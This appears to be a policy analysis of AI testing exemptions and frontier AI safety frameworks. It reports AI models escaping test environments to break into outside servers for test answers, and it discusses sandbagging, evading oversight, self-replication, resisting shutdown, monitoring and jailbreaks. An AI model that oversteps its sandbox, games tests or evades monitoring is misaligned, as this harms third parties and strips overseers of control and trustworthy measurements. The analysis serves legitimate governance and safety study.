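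The SEC has granted waivers for decades, but offices outside the responsible agency much less often have the power to impose them. The rule about silence also shifts the burden of proof. If an agency with enough staff to examine 20 applications in 90 days received 50, the other 30 would reach the White House office without an expert's objection, however dangerous they were. The AI Act also treats silence as approval for field tests, but those tests last at most a year and require consent and reversible decisions.

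Ten years is long for a test, compared with three years for Upstart's first letter and the five the SEC gave trading venues. After that long, a waiver could be as hard to withdraw as the grace period for e-cigarettes was.

### Pilots inside federal agencies

American agencies also use AI themselves, and they can partly exempt their own trials from the rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memo M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. Afterwards it must monitor the system, maintain human oversight, and give people a way to appeal.

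The memo lets an agency run a pilot without these practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency must give people affected by the system notice and a chance to opt in or out where possible, and it must still follow the minimum practices wherever practicable. But the memo sets no numerical limits on scale or duration, and the officer who certifies the pilot is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

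Some leniency is sensible because an agency may be able to learn in three weeks that a tool is useless, while a full impact assessment might take longer. But a small pilot reduces the number of people who can be harmed without reducing the harm to each one. A disabled veteran who wrongly loses a benefit in a pilot is as badly off as one who loses it after full rollout. Appeals are little burden on the agency when there are few participants, so there is little reason to omit them.

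### What the research exemption leaves out

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions", which needs the kind of permit described above. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

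*Testbed Europe* explains that a company cannot get the exemption just by calling its product a "beta", because supplying a system free of charge can still count as putting it on the market. An ordinary commercial chatbot also does not become a research system just because a researcher uses it.

The exemption makes sense for most research. Developers build thousands of prototypes, and few of them affect anyone outside the building. If each one needed documentation and official approval, small laboratories would suffer most and the public would gain almost nothing. The table compares the exemption with the permits.

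| | Who must agree | What the company or agency is excused from | Longest term | If officials do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act sandbox | National authority | Fines, if it follows the plan | Set in the plan | No entry |
| AI Act field test | National authority | Full compliance before the test | Six months, plus six | Approved after 30 days in some countries |
| Utah agreement (2024 law) | State office and agencies | Penalties or rules named in the agreement | 12 months, plus 12 | No agreement |
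| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | White House science office | Federal rules named in the waiver | Ten years with renewals | Agency presumed to have no objection |
| US agency pilot | The agency's own AI officer | Minimum practices that are not practicable | "Limited" | No outside official decides |
| AI Act research exemption | Nobody | The Act | Until the product goes on the market or into service | Nobody needs to ask |

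The exemption is based on the assumption that a test stays inside the laboratory. This is nearly always true of a hiring program, which can do little until someone connects it to real applicants. The assumption is less reliable for an agent that can connect itself to the internet, because it could act outside the laboratory during the test.

### Tests that reached other organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. According to Faegre Drinker, one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed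 that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Three organisations in 141,000 runs is roughly one for every 47,000, so a company that checked its test environment with a few hundred trial runs would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The rate is also a poor guide to future tests, because it could be much higher for a more capable model or a different kind of test.

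European officials had no advance notice of any of this. The Next Web quoted Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complaining about OpenAI's case: "We learned of it from a corporate blog."

The two companies first gave documents voluntarily to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

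On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it could fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

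### Whether the exemption covers an escape

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the companies did not violate the AI Act, which he told Euronews "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's wording supports him, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its models to enter other people's servers. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also reads the Act as exempting tests before release.

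An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews another reading, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Commission officials compare such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

The comparison supports new rules better than it supports the official's reading of the existing ones. Governments keep viruses in laboratories through separate containment rules, which apply before anything gets out, rather than through consumer product law. The AI Act has few rules of that kind, and a duty that begins only after an escape cannot prevent it.

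MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how the exception for real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. The Commission might invoke the exception because the model reached a real company's servers, but an accident does not fit the definition very well. If it did, the companies would have needed a permit for something they did not know they were doing.

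People familiar with the European Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment, which is a more promising argument. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from the models' development, sale or use. The Commission says these include risks from a model's ability to act on its own. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

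This argument works best for a model that is already on sale. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was available in the EU when OpenAI ran the test, OpenAI's further tests of it would not be exempt. Testing the unreleased model could still be exempt. The legal answer would then depend on what each model did, although the break-in at Hugging Face was the same either way.

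The companies could also object to the timing. Their duties as developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their incidents.

Even if the AI Act does not apply, other laws do. The exemption itself requires testers to obey the rest of EU law. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies, including both of these. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. European victims may have a harder time, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability. Benifei discussed the gaps this left with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

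### Supervising tests without approving each one

A permit might not have kept the agents inside. OpenAI's engineers believed that their environment was sealed and would probably have said so in an application. An official who knew less about the system might well have accepted the claim. But the authority that granted the permit would have known about the tests. Under the AI Act's rules for field tests, the company would also have had to report a serious incident and suspend the test if it could not fix the problem. The authority could have sent inspectors without first having to argue about whether the law applied.

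The difference matters most for harms that companies do not disclose. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the Commission on the AI Act, have raised concerns that many incidents go unreported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed theirs, which hurt their reputations somewhat. A law that relies on such disclosures favors companies that keep quiet or never review their old test runs.

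Lawmakers are now discussing whether to amend the Act, MLex reported. Requiring approval for each test would be impractical when one company has more than 141,000 runs to review. The rules for biological laboratories are a more practical model. In many countries, a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes needs approval for its premises and safety procedures and must report accidents, but does not need a new licence for every experiment. A similar rule for AI could apply only to companies that test the most capable agents. They would have to meet a containment standard, monitor tests as they run, and report any escape within a few days. A university group with a small model would keep its current exemption.

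## Which capabilities frontier AI safety frameworks cover

An AI developer's safety framework begins with a list of dangerous capabilities. If a capability is missing from the list, the framework provides no tests or safeguards for it, however much harm it could do. Companies mostly write these lists themselves, and some have left a capability out, or treated it more lightly, because nobody knows how to test for it yet.

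### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, deals only with severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI puts a capability in its stricter tier, the "Tracked Categories", if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
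- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model, a described path from a capability to a harm, ends in harm of that size.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

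Three capabilities qualified: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research (which OpenAI calls self-improvement).

Four of these criteria describe the danger, but "measurable" describes the state of OpenAI's tests. Because a capability must meet all five, measurability affects the outcome only for capabilities that meet the other four, which are dangerous by OpenAI's own standards. The criterion can therefore exclude a serious danger only because no good test for it exists.

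OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological weapons in 2023, but moved them to a lighter tier in 2025. It explained that the necessary expertise is classified, so outsiders cannot fully study what a model adds, and that building a bomb requires fissile material and special equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. The physical barriers are a good reason for lighter treatment, but secrecy alone would be a poor one because it only makes the danger harder to assess.

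### How autonomous replication lost its place

A model capable of autonomous replication could copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the money and computing power to keep running without its developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included this capability in a tracked category called model autonomy. A model would reach the top level, Critical, if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at Critical after safeguards were applied.

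In 2025 OpenAI split model autonomy into separate parts. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction) to a lighter tier, the "Research Categories". OpenAI said the threat models for those two capabilities were "not yet sufficiently mature to receive the scrutiny of Tracked Categories".

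OpenAI did not publish how it judged each criterion. Replication looks net new because, although computer worms have copied themselves for decades, they cannot earn money to rent servers. It also looks irremediable, or close to it, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such a model would be very difficult to control. Plausibility and severity are less certain. To kill thousands of people, the escaped copies would have to do something more, such as attack a power grid.

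It is also uncertain whether replication meets OpenAI's measurability criterion, which calls for evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. In the same month that OpenAI published its framework, the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which tests some of the skills that replication requires, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. But a model could pass every one of those tests and still be unable to cause severe harm.

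The omission is smaller than it looks because OpenAI's definition of replication covers only severe harm that a model does without using a capability OpenAI already tracks. A model that broke into servers to store its copies would therefore count as a hacking risk and get the stricter treatment, though one that paid for its servers with money from fraud might not.

OpenAI also knew in 2023 that the science was immature and called its thresholds for every category speculative, but it still tracked autonomy. By 2025 it was treating immaturity as a reason to put a capability in the lighter tier.

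### What each tier requires

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI maintains a threat model and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It evaluates every covered model before release, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. A model that reaches High for biological weapons or hacking needs tighter security, and it needs safeguards against misuse before release. For self-improvement, High requires only the tighter security.

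A model that reaches High for hacking also needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that no other category triggers these safeguards. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

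For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. It will review each category "periodically", with no set schedule. The framework lists a "potential response" for each category but sets no thresholds, and OpenAI does not promise to test for the capability before each release.

| Research Category | The capability | Potential response |
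|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown | Make it a Tracked Category |
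| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require safeguards that withstand this |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone develop such a threat undetected | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The lighter tier can therefore matter a lot for a model already rated High in another area. If OpenAI followed its table, a model rated High for biological weapons would also need a report on misalignment, which would answer part of the critique. But the word "potential" leaves open whether OpenAI has to do any of this.

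OpenAI commits to the least on replication. Its listed response is to move the category to the stricter tier, but it names no test result or date that would trigger the move. A company that receives accelerated approval for a drug must run a confirmatory trial for the FDA, whereas OpenAI can leave replication in the lighter tier for as long as the threat model stays immature.

Sandbagging also weakens the evidence for the stricter tier. A model that hid its hacking skill would score below the threshold, and OpenAI would have an incorrect measurement that looked reliable.

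### The case for concentrating on what can be measured

If a company cannot test whether a model has crossed a threshold, it may end up applying expensive safeguards to every model or to none, depending on who argues most persuasively. A long list of capabilities can also take attention away from the worst dangers. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar on severity, saying it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

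It can also make sense to test for a less likely danger first if the test for it is better. Suppose a company has one testing team and faces two equally severe dangers. There is a 2% chance that the next model has danger A, and the available test would detect it 80% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the model has danger B, but the test for B would detect it only 10% of the time. Testing for A therefore has a 1.6% chance of finding a real danger, and testing for B has a 1% chance. The team should test for A first, although B is five times as likely.

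The answer changes if the team can improve the test for B, because raising its detection rate to 50% would raise the chance of finding a real danger to 5%. This is the best argument for Research Categories, provided the company pays for the research.

None of this justifies leaving danger B without safeguards. A company can isolate a model from the internet or monitor its actions without first measuring how well it could replicate. These measures cost money, but they can reduce several dangers at once, including some that nobody has described yet.

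OpenAI has since adopted a safeguard of this kind. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company announced that it would monitor all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A model's overall capability triggers the monitoring, so it applies whether or not OpenAI has a test for replication. However, OpenAI still has to know what to look for, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

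The change followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The incident shows that a company can misjudge a model even when it has tests for the relevant capability. It does not show that moving replication to the lighter tier did any damage, because hacking was already a Tracked Category.

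OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. It was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra as Critical in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that the company was working on a framework for this.

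### Exploratory levels at Google DeepMind and an exclusion at Cohere

Google DeepMind has handled immature categories differently. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, included two exploratory levels for misalignment. A model would reach the lower level if it understood its situation and evaded basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". It would reach the higher level if the company still could not rule this out while monitoring the model's outputs. Google DeepMind called this part of the framework "illustrative only" and set no security measures for it. For the higher level, it proposed only future research.

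Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced both levels in April with a single "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. Its definition is almost the same as the old lower level's, but it is no longer labeled exploratory. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. If that risk is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The requirements are lighter than at a Critical level, where the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough.

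The old higher level has no direct successor. For more serious misalignment risks, Google DeepMind now relies on Critical levels for how far a model speeds up or automates AI research. These are easier to assess because the company can observe the pace of its own research. But research ability is a proxy for the danger itself, much as tumour size is for survival. It would fail as a warning if a model became very good at evading oversight but remained a mediocre researcher.

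The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on Google DeepMind. If its tests for stealth are poor, it will find the danger harder to rule out, and the model should reach the level sooner. Under OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, poor tests are a reason to keep a capability in the lighter tier. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Google DeepMind decides for itself what counts as ruling something out.

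A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the new level in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but called its definition "notably vague", because the company does not explain which evaluations would show that a model has reached it. That criticism supports the case for focusing on measurable capabilities. Still, a vague level is more useful than none if it triggers a risk assessment, because staff then have an occasion to look for the danger.

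Google DeepMind's capability level for harmful manipulation is still exploratory, meaning that its definition may change. A model would reach it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in harm on a severe scale. The company recommends the same security for this level as for hacking, so it has not used the exploratory status as a reason for weaker protection.

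Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, went further than OpenAI in the other direction. Cohere (2025) presented its framework as part of a focus on "real-world risks" and the needs of its business customers. The company left out the danger of models acting autonomously, arguing that research into it is still immature. Cohere called the framework a first version that it would update, but does not appear to have replaced it.

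Cohere could have given a better reason for the omission. Its models are less capable than the leading ones and mostly do office work for known customers, so the risk that one escapes and survives on its own is probably low. That reason would no longer apply if Cohere built a much more capable model, but Cohere could cite immature evidence to excuse the omission for any model until the research improves.

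### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

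Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks. They focused on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking, and did not define a process for detecting new threats. On loss of control, most described open research questions instead of safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". Its 2025 framework drops the phrase and relies on a general risk assessment and periodic reviews.

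Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against a standard that draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. One of the researchers was also the lead author of that standard. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also involve judgement, and another team might weight the criteria differently.

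The study graded written commitments rather than practice. A company could lose points for not promising to search for new dangers, even if it searches for them very well, or gain points for a promise it ignores. Written commitments still matter to outsiders, who often have no other way to predict what a company will do.

The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For identifying risks, it would score 47%, compared with a median of 16%. A typical company could therefore close much of the gap by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made, which weakens the excuse that the science is too young. But even this combination would earn less than half the marks for identifying risks, so some of the problem may be hard for everyone.

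The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of evidence. Anthropic again came first overall, but OpenAI led on risk assessment because its evaluations were broader and its outside testing more varied. This suggests that OpenAI tests more than most of its competitors, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI would find a danger nobody had thought to test for.

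### What the law adds

Two sets of rules now limit what companies can leave out. One is the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, even if the tests for them are poor: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

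Signatories must also look for other serious risks their models might create. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a particular skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published templates to help companies write a framework under the Code. One version of its *Safety and Security Framework* has separate headings for exploratory evaluation, open-ended testing and using the findings. A company that followed this version would have the kind of process that SaferAI found missing.

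The Code allows lighter review of models that resemble known safe ones, which is the reverse of an exemption for novelty. For a given risk, a developer can compare a new model with an earlier one that it has already assessed as acceptable. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and nothing else suggests greater danger, it counts as "similarly safe or safer", and the developer doesn't need an independent outside evaluation of that risk. The comparison is weakest for capabilities without good benchmarks, since two models could score the same on hacking while one was far better at manipulating people.

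California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must also cover models they use only internally, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. However, they cannot leave out loss of control, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

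OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These thresholds are far below those in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers all four risks specified in the EU's Code, including harmful manipulation.

OpenAI tracked a similar category, persuasion, in 2023 but dropped it in 2025, saying that the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. The 2026 document covers the subject again but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a network of accounts that spreads propaganda, but it reveals much less about whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind.

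For loss of control, OpenAI set three tiers and called them mostly exploratory. One example at the top tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. That is close to autonomous replication, which OpenAI had judged a year earlier to be too immature to track. OpenAI was evidently able to describe a level of danger even though the threat model was immature. But it did not attach particular safeguards to each tier, so reaching the top one would not automatically trigger the halt that the Preparedness Framework requires at its Critical level.

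| Risk | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's legal document, 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers | Critical level |
| Nuclear weapons | Tracked | Research Category | Included, with no tiers of its own | Part of a wider Critical level for weapons |
| Manipulation | Tracked, as persuasion | Left out | Included, with no tiers | Exploratory Critical level |
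| Replication or loss of control | Tracked, as model autonomy | Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Lower level for stealth |

The law has so far changed which capabilities companies list in their frameworks more than how they handle them. It has also done little to raise the grade of Mistral, the leading European developer, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. But that index appeared in July 2026, shortly before the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

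When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, but it named the new document as its official framework under SB 53. California might find it harder to seek a fine if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind has kept a single framework, which makes its promises easier to enforce but also gives it a reason to promise less.

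## What AI developers do when no test can settle the risk

A safety framework lists the dangers a company should look for, but the company must also decide what to do when its tests cannot show whether a danger is present. Developers have responded in four ways: they have assumed the danger is present, replaced the test with a written argument, tried to build a better test, or waited.

### Assuming the worse answer

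Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), though it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the protections. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. But nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the trial could not show how much the model would help in practice.

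The protections were filters against a narrow range of dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Such precautions are worth adopting if they cost less than the loss they would prevent multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. Safeguards that would prevent a loss 50 times their cost are therefore worthwhile once that probability is above 2%. Halting development costs far more than adding filters, so the same danger must be more probable to justify it.

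A company that writes its own requirements can also make them easier to meet. Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The standard no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal the model. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed the standard because its analysis had improved or because it was about to miss the requirement.

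OpenAI likewise slowed Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level. It based that conclusion on a few days of tests and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

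On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two-week pause followed both the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra, so it does not show how much an inconclusive test alone would slow OpenAI.

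OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The release came 27 days after the "cannot rule out" assessment. The confirmation changed little because OpenAI had already been treating the model as Critical for most of August.

OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other layers of protection to catch the rest, but its framework sets no refusal rate at which a Critical model becomes safe to release. The precautions also hindered people who defend computer systems, because at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI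 expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate tasks.

The episode also helped persuade OpenAI to revise its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building.

With both Opus 4 and Astra, the company was warned by a change in its test results, because tests that had clearly ruled out a capability in earlier models no longer did. When no test for a capability exists, a company gets no such warning. Nobody can rule the capability out for any model, so a company that always assumed the worst would have to put its strictest safeguards on every model, including those that plainly pose little danger. Someone must first decide that a particular worry is serious enough to act on.

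### Replacing fixed tests with arguments

Anthropic has been moving away from fixed tests since 2024. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified evaluations in advance and called for a sixfold safety margin, so that the tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, because its methods could not confidently predict the margin.

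In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the specified tests with an "affirmative case", an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model is still far enough from a capability threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

By February 2026, the arguments were also becoming harder to make. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such analysis only for models above the threshold.

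Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In the current text, Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. For each threat model, Anthropic must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose any notable departure from the safeguards described in the previous report.

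Anthropic must disclose its criteria for choosing threat models, so outsiders can ask why a danger was left out. Every report must cover at least four: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Hacking, the capability that slowed Astra, is not one of the four, though Anthropic says it addresses other concerns outside this policy. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

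A written argument can draw on evidence that no single test captures, such as how a company trained a model and how closely it monitors the model's behaviour. But a skilled writer can also argue for a conclusion the company has already reached, so it matters who judges the argument. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The report needs both bodies' approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

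Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, so the comments may arrive after its executives have decided.

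The trigger for outside review is also hard to define. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement each year. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

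### What Anthropic gave up

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now lists separately what it thinks the whole industry should do and what it plans to do alone.

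Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the research threshold. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. The second promise might not apply even if every rival were careful. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each of five rivals, it would have only a 33% chance of obtaining it for all five. Anthropic clarified in April that it can pause in other situations too, but it has not promised to.

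Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped write version 3.0, defended it when it came out. He argued that rigid promises can distort a company's judgement, because when a required safeguard proves impractical, staff come under pressure to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold or to read the requirement more loosely. He preferred ambitious goals that the company could reach, and he doubted that one company's pause would do much good. The change to the security standard just before the Opus 4 release may be an example of the pressure he described.

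The Centre for the Governance of AI saw value in the Risk Reports but criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected mainly because people had relied on the old promise. He argued that when a company drops a promise because it has become hard to keep, people have less reason to believe the next one.

Karnofsky's point about rivals explains why Anthropic would not promise to stop alone, but not why outside review is so rarely compulsory, since a company can show its reports to outsiders whatever its competitors do. The new policy also makes Mowshowitz's objection harder to answer, because the policy requires more trust than the old one. Outsiders could ask whether Anthropic had run a specified test, but now they must largely take the company's word that its argument leaves out nothing important. Still, the old promise was weaker than it seemed if Anthropic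 would have avoided a pause by deciding that each new model was just below the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Measuring a danger more directly can reduce some of the uncertainty about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a test of whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

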